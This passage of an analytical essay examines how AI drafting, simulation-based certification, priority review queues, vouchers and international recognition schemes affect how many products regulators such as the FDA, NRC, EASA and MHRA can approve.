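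But AI also makes applications easier to write, so companies may file more of them. A company that used to file for its three best products might file for thirty. As early as 2020, e-cigarette makers applied for millions of products at once. By the end of 2025, drug companies were piloting AI agents for medical writing and regulatory work, according to BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier*.

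The size of this effect depends on what else an application requires. A new drug needs clinical trials, which cost far more than the paperwork, so cheaper writing alone would probably not bring many more new drugs to the FDA. A patent application needs little besides the text, so patent offices are more vulnerable.

Applications may also get longer, because a company can add a thousand pages at almost no cost. If applications doubled in length while AI let reviewers read twice as fast, throughput would not change. Even if applications grew only 10% longer each year and their number stayed the same, the extra reading would cancel out a doubling of reading speed in about seven years.

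Regulators can respond with page limits, standard formats, or fees that rise with the hours a review takes, as the NRC's did before it capped them. Using AI to check AI-written applications would also help, but if the company and the regulator relied on similar models, both might miss the same mistake.

### Why people still make the decisions

The law often requires an agency to make its own assessment. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets reactor companies reuse test data from military and Department of Energy projects. The rule states that nothing in it allows the agency to "forego an independent review". An agency could still use software in such a review, but it would remain responsible for the result.

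US courts can overturn a regulatory agency's decision if the agency cannot give adequate reasons for it. An agency would have trouble justifying a refusal if its software gave a different answer for the same application the next day.

Confidentiality is another concern, because the FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to help it judge another's. When the agency kept its data in more than 40 separate systems, staff would have found it hard to mix companies' data by accident. Skadden warns that a single AI-searchable platform makes such mixing easier, and that the affected company might never find out. The FDA says it does not train Elsa on companies' data and can trace the sources of Elsa's answers.

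Requiring a human signature would not by itself limit growth very much, since a hundred officials who spent an hour on each decision could sign 180,000 a year. The limit comes from how much they have to read and understand before they sign. If an official has an hour for an application that used to take a team two years to review, the software has in effect made the decision, even if the official is legally responsible for it.

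A regulator could test whether that was safe by having human reviewers also assess a random sample of the applications and comparing the results. But as with audits of private certifiers, a sample of practical size would probably miss a rare fatal error. Regulators are therefore likely to automate reviews of familiar, low-risk products first. They would have the least evidence about how the software handles unfamiliar designs, and an improvement loop depends on getting those designs approved.

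## Replacing physical tests with analysis and simulation

The AI tools at the FDA and the NRC help with the reading and writing in a review, but a new aircraft still needs flight tests and a new implant still needs fatigue tests. Certification by analysis could shorten the delay from physical testing. It lets a company use validated calculation or simulation instead of a physical test to show that its product meets a rule.

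Aircraft makers already combine physical tests with analysis, testing some critical loads and calculating the rest, because testing every case would take too many aircraft. *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memo on aircraft structures from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a shift towards calculation. However, aircraft certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025), a paper by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and other engineers from NASA, Boeing, Airbus and the German Aerospace Center.

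### From a model to accepted evidence

The company first defines the question the model will help answer. It should be specific, such as whether a metal implant would resist fatigue fracture under the worst load it is likely to meet. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, according to FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on guidance the agency issued in November 2023. The company also estimates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much other evidence there is and how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient.

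Engineers then verify the code, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Most structural simulations divide an object into many small pieces and calculate how each one moves. If the answer changes noticeably when engineers use smaller pieces, the original pieces were too large. Verification needs no measurements of the real product.

Engineers still need physical tests to validate a model. They compare its predictions with tests on small samples of material, then structural details, then large components and sometimes a whole aircraft. EASA wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that they cannot adjust the model to match. Predicted deformations should usually fall within 5% of the measured ones, and stresses and strains within 10%. If they do not, further measurements may show where the model is wrong. A model tuned only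 to fit one set of tests may be inaccurate under other conditions.

The next step is to quantify the uncertainty. Parts vary in size and strength, and engineers only partly understand some physical processes, such as turbulence. They can run the model many times with different inputs and see how much the results vary. In 2020, however, this method was still used mostly in research, and industry relied on safety factors. For example, a wing that must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity in flight might have to survive 3.75 times the force of gravity in a test rig.

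The NASA report *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021) sets out a separate programme for developing ways to quantify uncertainty. About a year later, one of its co-authors, the Stanford professor Juan Alonso, told the journalist Button that regulators would not find the models credible without estimates of uncertainty, and that no method was yet "ready for prime time".

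The problem was still open in 2025, when Bekemeyer and colleagues set an exercise for other engineers. Participants must calculate the loads on an antenna cover mounted on a standard NASA aircraft shape and estimate the total uncertainty in their answer. Results are due at a conference in January 2027. The exercise does not specify how much confidence a regulator should require, and the industry would have to settle that with the authorities.

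The company and the regulator must also agree on the range of conditions in which they will trust the model. The FDA recommends that companies present their whole plan before they start collecting evidence. Their application should then include a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results.

### What simulation has replaced

Adding an antenna to an airliner is the best-established example in aviation. The antenna sits on top of the fuselage under a streamlined cover called a radome, typically about three metres long. The radome could disturb the air behind it and make the aircraft vibrate. Manufacturers normally have to show in flight that an aircraft does not vibrate excessively, but the FAA and EASA accept an airflow simulation as evidence that adding a radome does not change the result of the original flight test. Companies have certified large antennas by analysis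 since the early 2000s.

The simulation replaces new vibration flights, but it depends on the flight tests of the aircraft without the antenna. The installation must also meet other rules, including those on bird strikes and fatigue. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, told Button that analysis of this kind typically reduces the number of flight tests, but did not say how much time it saves.

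Certification flights for a new airliner usually take 12 to 18 months. Gregg hoped analysis could eventually replace half of them. If the time fell in proportion, a manufacturer would save six to nine months, or 6% to 9% of the time the Boeing 787 took from application to approval. If inventions doubled every year, even that saving would raise the number in use by 41% to 68%.

Medical device companies simulate how much a metal implant heats up during an MRI scan. The implant absorbs energy from the scanner's radio waves and could damage the surrounding tissue. Measuring this heating in patients would be very difficult, so companies validate the model with a laboratory experiment. A clinical study could hardly provide the evidence that the simulation does, so any figure for time saved would be hypothetical. The FDA describes a similar approach to fracture risk, in which a company combines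 a stress simulation with physical fatigue tests.

Simulation can also save time without replacing a test. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. Investigators concluded that a simulation could have shown the company beforehand that its target take-off speed was unachievable. The aircraft received its certificate about a year later than planned.

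### Tests that more units can share

How long a test takes sometimes depends on how many units a company can run at once. Suppose it has to show that a part fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, a part that only just missed the standard should have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. The test therefore needs

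t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For one failure in 100,000 hours, this comes to about 300,000 failure-free hours. (If one unit fails along the way, the total rises to about 474,000.)

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed | One unit | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years | 4 months |
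| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

A company can afford to test 10,000 valves but not 10,000 airliners, and even 10,000 units are too few to verify the strictest reliability standards in a practical time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and developers of such systems could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

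Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the limit. One is for developers to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, finding the last fault they would need to fix would alone take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting, but this works only if the versions rarely fail together. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than expected by chance.

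Running the software faster than real time could help if it receives inputs infrequently. If a program received one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test, it could meet the same standard in a little over a year of testing. Flight-control software already handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much.

Computing is now cheap enough that a company could run a million copies of flight-control software in simulated aircraft and collect three billion hours in about four months. But these hours count only if the simulation produces the situations that would make the software fail. A million copies would all miss a fault that appears only in weather the simulation leaves out. The limit is also less severe for less demanding standards. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, found that developers can measure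 software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### Tests that take calendar time

Splitting test hours across many units works only if old units are no more likely to fail than new ones. For example, testing a thousand parts for 300 hours each won't detect wear that starts after 20,000 hours.

Metal fatigue is a common cause of such wear. Small cracks grow each time a load bends the metal. Engineers can shorten a fatigue test by leaving out the time between loads. If a rig applied the loads of one flight every five minutes, it could put an airframe through 120,000 flights in about 14 months. A machine that flexed a heart stent 50 times a second could reproduce ten years of heartbeats in 85 days. Testing ten airframes at once would show how much their lifespans vary, but it would not produce the first result any sooner.

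Trusting simulation before fatigue tests are finished can be expensive. The US Defense Department thought simulation was mature enough to let the F-35 fighter's manufacturer build aircraft while testing continued, according to *Certification by Analysis (CbA)*, a blog post by the simulation software company ESRD. In 2011, the officer in charge wanted to slow production because fatigue tests and analysis were revealing so many potential cracks. The post is a weak source on why the programme ran late, but the potential cracks were found only after production had begun.

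Other kinds of ageing are harder to speed up. Creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load. Nuclear fuel changes as neutrons damage it over years in a reactor, and a medicine can break down on the shelf. An accelerated test uses more heat or more intense radiation to produce the same damage sooner. For a simple chemical reaction, the speed-up from raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ (in kelvin) is

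e^((E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where E is the energy needed to start the reaction and R is a physical constant. Six months at 40°C can stand in for 19 months at 25°C if E is 60 kilojoules per mole, or for 41 months if E is 100. A company that guessed wrong about E could therefore badly overestimate a medicine's shelf life. Heat may also trigger a reaction that would never occur at room temperature.

Regulators can sometimes approve a product before its ageing tests finish. US rules allow the FAA to certify an airliner during its main fatigue test, as long as no aircraft in service makes more than half as many flights as the test has simulated. This works when damage builds up gradually and regulators can catch it by limiting use. A reactor vessel that turned out to weaken too quickly would be much harder to replace than an airliner.

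### Why new designs gain least

Engineers validate their models with tests of existing products, so the models are most reliable for similar products. EASA gives the example of an approved aircraft that its manufacturer wants to make heavier. The manufacturer can probably calculate the effect of the higher loads with its old model and perhaps a few more tests. But if it replaces metal with a composite material, it cannot use the old model to predict what happens when a bird hits the aircraft. It needs new tests and probably a new description of how the material breaks.

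Regulators have to use judgement for cases in between. EASA suggests that an applicant could set a threshold, such as 80% of the maximum allowable strain, and run more tests if the calculated strain exceeds it. Many small changes may also add up to a large one. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Button that the need for tests grows "the further you move away from where you are comfortable". In the 1960s, the AEC took the risk of relying on calculations of emergency cooling for reactors much larger than any yet built.

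The savings are therefore largest for products that change least. *Applicability of a Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty*, a NASA paper, likewise finds certification by analysis especially cost-effective for modified versions of certified aircraft. A growth process that depends on large improvements in each generation would benefit less, because each new design would fall outside the range of the old data.

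### Better models and automated laboratories

New physics models could extend that range, and automated laboratories could supply validation data faster. An opinion article in Aerospace America argues that virtual testing is the way to shorten the roughly decade-long process of bringing a new airliner into service.

This argument is strongest for airflow, because engineers know the underlying equations and mainly lack the computing power to solve them in detail. The usual method, which averages out turbulence, works well in cruise but poorly near a stall, where its estimate of a wing's maximum lift differs from a more detailed method's by 10% to 15%. According to Alonso, the detailed method needed 10,000 to 100,000 processor cores to simulate a whole aircraft near a stall in reasonable time. He expected it to become as cheap as the usual method within five to ten years. Gregg (2022), in *Towards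 Certification by Analysis for Flight Characteristics*, also reported progress towards predicting behaviour at the limits of flight, helped by faster chips.

Computing power helps less when the physics is uncertain, as when engineers have no law for how cracks spread through a new composite. A machine-learning model might find the pattern in test data, but the FDA's guidance does not cover purely data-driven models. Even where engineers know the physics well, they need to compare simulations with tests. Flutter, for example, is a dangerous vibration of an aircraft's wings or tail. *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification through an Integrated Virtual and Physical Testing*, a 2026 paper on flutter, proposes combining simulations with physical tests to speed up certification, and calls matching the two rigorously a key challenge.

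An automated laboratory could break thousands of material samples in a week and provide the data for the lowest level of validation. Tests of large components would still have to wait until someone had built them. For slow processes such as creep, a laboratory could start testing new alloys before anyone had a use for them, so a designer who later chose one might already have ten years of data.

This would help much less if the number of new materials doubled every year, because 99.9% of them would be less than ten years old at any time. Designers would have to choose between old materials with long records and new ones without them. Automated laboratories could therefore greatly shorten validation for properties that show up quickly, but they would help much less with ageing unless engineers learned to predict it from short tests.

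### The extra review work

Simulation mainly shortens the fixed delay, so fast growth starts sooner. If every generation has to wait for approval, the shorter delay also raises the growth rate. Simulation does not necessarily reduce the regulator's work, because somebody has to check the models too.

Replacing flight tests with simulation might free little of the regulator's staff time, judging roughly from the 787. FAA crews flew about 1,160 of the aircraft's test hours. If simulation had replaced half of these, and each flight hour took ten hours of staff time including preparation, the FAA would have saved 5,800 hours, about 3% of the 200,000 its specialists logged on the aircraft. If checking the simulations had taken more than 5,800 hours, the FAA would have needed more staff.

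Checking a model can require specialists the regulator does not have. Doeland said EASA lacked the knowledge to judge some software tools and the resources to acquire it, so the agency was pressing developers to write their own quality standards. A manufacturer's in-house program may have only a few users who might find errors, whereas widely used tools have many. Poor applications add to the regulator's work. According to Lenz (2022), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, the FDA complained that applications "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting their models.

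The regulator's work per application could fall if companies reused the same model. Suppose a regulator spent 1,000 hours assessing a model, and each simulation then saved it 20 hours compared with supervising a physical test. It would recover the time spent on the assessment after 50 simulations. A manufacturer of similar aircraft might reach that number within one project, but a company with an unfamiliar design would often need a new model and a new assessment.

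If a regulator were already at capacity, shorter tests would let companies join the queue sooner but would not increase the number of approvals. The extra work of reviewing models could even reduce it. If that work added 10% to the staff hours each application took, the same staff would decide about 9% fewer applications a year.

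## Priority review when capacity is scarce

A regulator that cannot decide every application promptly can choose which ones to decide first. Giving some applications priority shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for the rest, but it does not increase the number of applications the regulator decides each year.

### Two classes in one queue

Take a regulator that is busy 90% of the time, where the average application waits ten months before its review begins. The regulator now moves some applications to the front of the queue, without interrupting reviews already under way. Let *a* be the share of reviewers' time that priority applications take up, ρ the total load, and R the average wait for the review in progress to finish, here one month. The standard formulas are

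Wait with priority = R/(1 − a)

Wait without priority = R/((1 − a)(1 − ρ))

If every review takes the same amount of work, the waits are as follows.

| Share of applications with priority | Wait with priority | Wait without priority | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 11.0 months | 10 months |
| 30% | 1.4 months | 13.7 months | 10 months |
| 70% | 2.7 months | 27.0 months | 10 months |
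| All | 10 months | – | 10 months |

When a tenth of applications have priority, each of them waits almost nine months less and each of the others waits one month longer. When 70% have priority, the other 30% wait 17 months longer than they would if no applications had it.

The average stays at ten months because of Kleinrock's conservation law, which *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran, 2018) sets out for several classes. Under this law, the sum of the classes' average waits, each weighted by the share of reviewers' time that class takes up, is the same in whatever order the regulator reviews applications. The law holds only if, among other conditions, reviewers never sit idle while applications are waiting.

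Weighting waits by the amount of review work matters when some reviews take longer than others. Suppose two applications arrive together, one needing ten months of review and the other one month. If the short review goes first, the long one waits one month, and the average wait is half a month. If the long review goes first, the short one waits ten months, and the average wait is five months. Weighted by months of work, the total is ten either way (10 × 1 or 1 × 10). A regulator can therefore lower its average wait by taking easy applications first, which makes the difficult ones wait longer.

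The law also assumes that the regulator can keep up in the long run. Suppose instead that applications double every year, capacity grows 5% a year, and the two start equal. If 30% of applications have priority, they will fill the regulator's capacity after 1.9 years. From then on, the regulator will never decide an ordinary application, and a growing queue of priority applications will form. If only 10% have priority, they will fill capacity after 3.6 years.

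A gentler rule lets every application gain priority as it waits, some faster than others. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) analyses this rule for patients. Close to full load, a class that gains priority twice as fast as another waits half as long. Every class still gets served, but even the most urgent class's wait grows without limit as the load approaches 100%.

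### Expedited routes for new drugs

The FDA's deadline for reviewing a new drug is ten months, or six with priority, starting after a 60-day check that the application is complete. To qualify for priority review, a drug must treat a serious condition and have the potential to significantly improve safety or effectiveness. The agency has three other expedited routes, and a drug can use several at once. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports how many of the 46 new drugs its drug centre approved in 2025 used these routes.

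| Route | What the company gets | Share of new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | A goal of six months instead of ten | 46% |
| Fast track | More contact with the FDA, which can review the application in parts | 39% |
| Breakthrough therapy | The fast-track benefits plus intensive guidance, including from senior managers | 33% |
| Accelerated approval | Approval on a surrogate or other early measure, with later trials to confirm the benefit | 24% |
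| At least one of these | | 72% |

Accelerated approval mainly shortens the trials, not the wait for review. Breakthrough status uses staff time before the company has even applied.

Priority review does little to ration scarce review capacity because so many applications receive it. Among applications for new drugs submitted in the 2024 fiscal year, 40 had priority and 33 did not, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

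There is little sign that priority review delayed the standard applications. The FDA decided 93% of them on time, compared with 95% of the priority ones. An older trade report, Pink Sheet's *Priority And Standard Review Times Increasingly Similar As Application Totals Diverge*, found that standard reviews had become faster as more companies used the priority route. The most likely explanation is that the FDA had enough reviewers to meet both deadlines. The queue in the table above better describes an agency with too few reviewers to do so.

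These figures could miss some delays to other work, though. The FDA's deadlines do not cover its reviews of early trial plans or its monitoring of drugs already on sale, so staff could fall behind on that work without missing a review goal. For 2024 submissions, the agency met all ten of its review goals but only 25 of 32 goals for meetings and other procedures. This pattern would result if managers moved staff to the most visible deadlines, but it does not show that priority reviews caused the missed goals.

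### Vouchers that companies can sell

A company can also buy priority. The FDA may give a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for a drug for certain neglected diseases or rare childhood diseases. That company can use the voucher to get a six-month review for a later, unrelated drug, or sell it to another company.

By 2019 the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers, and companies had sold 17 of them for between $67 million and $350 million each (RAPS, 2020). The programme for childhood diseases lapsed in late 2024, and Congress restored it on 3 February 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program*, 2026). Fortress Biotech announced a sale for $205 million that month (Salgaller, *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*, 2026), and Rocket Pharmaceuticals sold another voucher for $180 million in April. Both sales came after the extension,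 which runs to at least 2029, so buyers were not simply paying for the last few vouchers, a point also made in BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026).

The buyer paid $180 million to save four months, or about $1.5 million a day. Very little of such a payment goes to the FDA, which collected almost $44 million in extra fees for the first 16 vouchers used, or about $2.7 million each. The rest rewards the company that developed the qualifying drug, which is the programme's purpose.

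The extra fees may not help the reviewers who get the extra work. The FDA told GAO that it could not predict which medical field a voucher would affect, so it could not hire the right specialists in time. The agency had already opposed renewing the childhood-disease programme in 2016, according to RAPS's *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*. It objected to giving fast reviews to drugs that neither treated a serious condition nor offered a significant improvement.

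### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a different kind of voucher, which companies cannot sell. The agency promised a decision in one to two months for products that served one of five national priorities. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists these as responding to a health crisis, providing breakthrough treatments, meeting large unmet medical needs, moving production to the United States, and making treatment more affordable.

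The first approval under the voucher program, in December 2025, was for Augmentin XR, an old antibiotic relaunched to strengthen domestic supply. Later approvals included the first gene therapy for a genetic form of hearing loss. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products that received them, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*.

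Critics doubted that reviewers could do the work properly in the time allowed. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, said the FDA lacked the resources to do its usual detailed review in one or two months, according to PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*. The agency delayed two of the reviews, partly because of safety concerns, including a patient's death. The delays suggest that reviewers could still take more time when they saw a problem.

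The programme also started when staff were scarce. The FDA's drug centre lost 1,093 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA's New Fast Drug Review Plan Comes With Trade-Offs for Pharma*. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, said the programme penalised the review staff and "probably penalizes all other applications", as Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* reports. No published figures confirm the effect on other applications, but the conservation law predicts it for an agency without spare capacity.

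Part of the speed came from reviewing sections of an application before the final trial results arrived. BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security* points out that if the trial then fails, the FDA has wasted its review of the drug's manufacturing and toxicology. Shortening one review this way can therefore reduce the number of reviews the same staff can finish.

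The FDA had awarded no new vouchers since Commissioner Makary left in May 2026. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme and that new requests were making no progress, but the government said the pilot was continuing. Products that still hold vouchers may return to 10-to-12-month reviews, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

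### The patent office's paid fast track

The US patent office gives priority to applicants who pay an extra fee. They get a final decision within about 12 months, while the average applicant waits 22 months for just a first decision. The office limits how many requests it accepts each year. USPTO's *2025 Increase of the Annual Limit on Accepted Requests for Prioritized Examination* (2025) raised the limit from 15,000 to 20,000 after requests passed 15,000 in the 2024 fiscal year. The limit started at 10,000 in 2011 and has since grown by about 5% a year.

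The office argued that the increase would not lengthen the average wait across all applications. The conservation law supports this, but ordinary applicants can wait longer even if the average stays the same. Twenty thousand requests are about 4% of yearly filings, and if each saved 20 months, the other applicants would wait almost a month longer. Ordinary applicants may not have waited longer in the end, because the office also expected the extra income to help it build capacity and had ended several other programmes that let applications jump the queue.

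The limit protects them in a way the FDA's system does not. The FDA gives priority to any drug that meets its standard, so many more good applications would mean many more priority reviews.

### How much selection can rescue

Choosing well which applications to review first could add a great deal of value if a few are worth far more than the rest. For example, if values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, one application in four is worth at least twice the minimum and one in a hundred is worth at least ten times the minimum. The most valuable fraction *q* of applications then accounts for √*q* of the total value, so the top 10% account for about 32%.

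If the regulator receives N applications a year and approves the best C of them, then

Approved value = average value × N × √(C/N) = average value × √(C × N)

If capacity C is fixed and N grows at rate g, approved value grows at rate g/2. If capacity also grows, at rate h, approved value grows at rate (g + h)/2.

The next table follows a regulator that approves 100 applications a year. It receives 100 in year 0, and the number doubles every year. Approved value in year 0 is 1. The fourth column uses an exponential distribution, in which very high values are much rarer. (The figures are arithmetic from assumed distributions, not estimates for real products.)

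| Year | All approved | Best 100, Pareto | Best 100, exponential | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 7.9 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1,024 | 15 | 1 |

Under the Pareto distribution, good selection preserves half of the growth rate, so approved value doubles every two years instead of every year. Scarce capacity still limits the rate, but much less than if it stopped growth.

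The result depends heavily on how rare extremely valuable applications are. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5, approved value would double every year and a half, and with an exponent of 3, every three years. Under the exponential distribution, the growth rate of approved value falls towards zero, even though the best 10% of applications hold 33% of the value, almost the same as in the Pareto case. A regulator therefore could not tell from the share held by today's best 10% how long selecting the best applications would keep approved value growing. Kortum's and Jones's models of research also differ in how rare extremely good ideas are.

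Ranking an application also has to take very little time. Suppose a full review takes 1,000 hours, ranking an application takes one hour, and the regulator has 100,000 hours a year. By year 10, ranking every application would take more hours than the regulator has. With a Pareto exponent of 2, the regulator does best by spending no more than half its hours on ranking. It reaches that limit after about nine years, when it ranks 50,000 applications and reviews the best 50. After that, further applications don't increase approved value, which stays at about 16 times its starting level unless the regulator gets more staff or ranks faster. A tool that halved the ranking time every year would keep approved value growing.

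Honest mistakes in ranking do less harm. Suppose the regulator's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and about two-thirds of its estimates are within a factor of two of the true value. The chosen applications are then worth about a fifth less than under perfect ranking. This percentage loss stays roughly constant as the number of applications grows, so it is a level effect.

Exaggeration by applicants is more dangerous. If companies can claim a breakthrough without penalty, they all will, and the regulator might as well choose at random. The FDA has some protection because it decides on priority after companies have finished their main trials, so it can look at the data. A regulator that had to rank designs before anyone tested them would depend much more on what applicants told it.

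### Auctions, merit and political choice

An auction would solve much of the ranking problem. The regulator could sort a million bids in seconds, and a company that exaggerated its product's value would have to pay for the exaggeration. If the regulator could keep the money and spend it on hiring, the auction would also add capacity, unlike priority alone. One drug voucher sold for $180 million, which would pay for more than 500,000 hours of review at the NRC's rate of $337 an hour.

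But companies would base their bids on expected profit. A cheap vaccine that could save many lives might lose to a profitable hair-loss drug. A company might also bid heavily to reach the market just before a rival with a nearly identical product, although patients would gain little from getting one a few months sooner. Auctions would work best for products whose benefits go mostly to paying customers, such as industrial machines.

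Designation by merit lets the regulator count benefits that no company can charge for. But it takes expert time, and a fixed standard can admit too many applications, as the FDA's figures suggest. Giving priority to the best tenth of applications instead would keep the priority class small enough to be useful. Reviewers would then have to compare unlike products, such as a cancer drug and a new antibiotic, and defend their choices to the companies that were not given priority.

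Political selection can take account of aims outside a regulator's expertise, such as keeping antibiotic production in the country. However, BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported that the national priority programme's selection process was so unclear that potential applicants could not judge their chances. CSPI's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a letter from opponents of the scheme, objected that it brought politics into the FDA's decisions. Selection preserves growth only if it gives priority to more valuable products, and favours to well-connected companies would make that less likely. Political priorities can also change faster than products develop, so a company that had spent years preparing for a two-month review could find that the programme had stopped when one official left.

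## Using other countries' approvals to pool capacity

A new cancer drug may go through full reviews in half a dozen countries, with each regulator reading much the same trial data. If regulators stopped repeating each other's work, the same staff could decide more applications. Reordering the queue cannot increase the number they decide.

### Degrees of pooling

In the loosest arrangement, regulators exchange data and opinions, but each examines the whole application. In a joint review, they divide the work, so one agency might assess the factory and another the clinical trials. Under reliance, a regulator starts from another's finished assessment and itself checks only parts of the application. Under recognition, the furthest step, a regulator accepts another authority's decision with little or no review, according to guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, *Playbook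 for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026).

New Zealand now comes close to automatically recognising overseas approvals of medicines. Since 3 July 2026, companies have been able to apply using approvals from two recognised overseas regulators, according to *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026) from Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator. Under the plan in the Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), Medsafe would decide within 30 working days. Companies would still submit the full raw data, but Medsafe would keep it for monitoring the medicine later instead of assessing it before the decision.

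Medsafe already had a reliance route, which handled about half of its approvals. New drugs took 198 working days on that route, compared with 244 for a full review, and generic drugs took 218, compared with 284. These savings of 19% and 23% are modest, but they measure elapsed time, and the savings in staff hours could be quite different.

### The UK's recognition procedure

The UK introduced its International Recognition Procedure on 1 January 2024. A company can use it if a regulator in the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore has approved the same product, according to *International Recognition Procedure* (2025) by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Simple cases should take 60 days. More than twenty conditions move an application to a 110-day route, including a first-in-class active substance, a gene therapy, or a main trial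 with no comparison group. As with simulation, the procedure therefore saves the least time for the least familiar products.

The next table shows how many days the MHRA took. The figures for late 2024 are averages from MHRA records, and those for September 2026 are medians from MHRA (2026).

| Route | Late 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, established medicines | 558 | 200 |
| Full review, new active substances | 252 | 86 |
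| Recognition, 60-day route | 55 | 60 |
| Recognition, 110-day route | 90 to 98 | 109 |

(The late 2024 figures leave out recognition reviews that the MHRA extended.)

In late 2024, an established medicine was approved about 500 days sooner through recognition than through a full review. Much of that difference came from a backlog on the national route, which the MHRA cleared in early 2025, according to a generic drug makers' group quoted by Pharmacy Business. By September 2026, the gap had narrowed to 140 days. Full reviews of new active substances were by then taking less time than the 110-day recognition route, although this comparison uses a one-month median, which may be based on very few drugs.

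The MHRA decided all recognition applications on time in September 2026, and 96% on time from April to September. Its median decision times of 60 and 109 days are almost exactly the time allowed, so reviewers may be working to the deadline. If so, these figures are little help in estimating how many reviewer hours recognition saves.

Companies can also wait longer than the target times. Wang, Zhang and Uddin, in *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure and Its Role*, counted 456 decisions by May 2025. New active substances on the 110-day route took 184 days on average. The MHRA can stop the clock for up to 60 days while a company answers questions, but even that would bring the total to only 170 days.

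Besides adopting recognition, the agency increased its headcount from 1,416 to 1,693 in two years, or about 9% a year, according to MHRA figures. It approved 921 products in the year to March 2026, 7% more than the year before, but the number of new medicines among them fell from 54 to 39. The procedure has therefore worked well at ordinary growth rates but has not yet been tested by a surge.

### Joint reviews of medicines

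The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK share reviews through the Access Consortium. *About Access*, from Singapore's regulator, HSA, gives rising workloads and limited resources as the reason. Typically, each scientific part of an application goes to one agency for review, the others check its work, and all agree on a single list of questions. Each country then makes its own decision. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025), a review written at the University of Melbourne and the drug company Eli Lilly, reports that the consortium had approved 60 new drugs this way by the end of 2023.

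Project Orbis, which the FDA started in May 2019, covers only cancer drugs. The FDA had approved 101 applications through it by September 2024, about a third for new drugs and most of the rest for new uses of existing ones. Canada had reviewed nearly 80 drugs or uses by the end of 2025, according to *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*. The partner agencies share questions and analyses, but each still conducts its own review, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*. In the most common version, the partner typically receives the application after the FDA has approved the drug and does not join the FDA's review meetings.

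Skerritt and colleagues compare these drugs with others that the same regulators reviewed. The table shows the median number of days saved. "Earlier application" means a shorter gap between the company's first application anywhere, usually in the United States, and its application in the regulator's country.

| Regulator | Access: earlier application | Access: shorter review | Orbis: earlier application | Orbis: shorter review |
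|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 | 27 | 395 | 23 days longer |
| Canada | 272 | 5 | 165 | 77 |
| Switzerland | 257 | 102 | 233 | 120 |
| Singapore | 347 | 86 | 39 | 94 |

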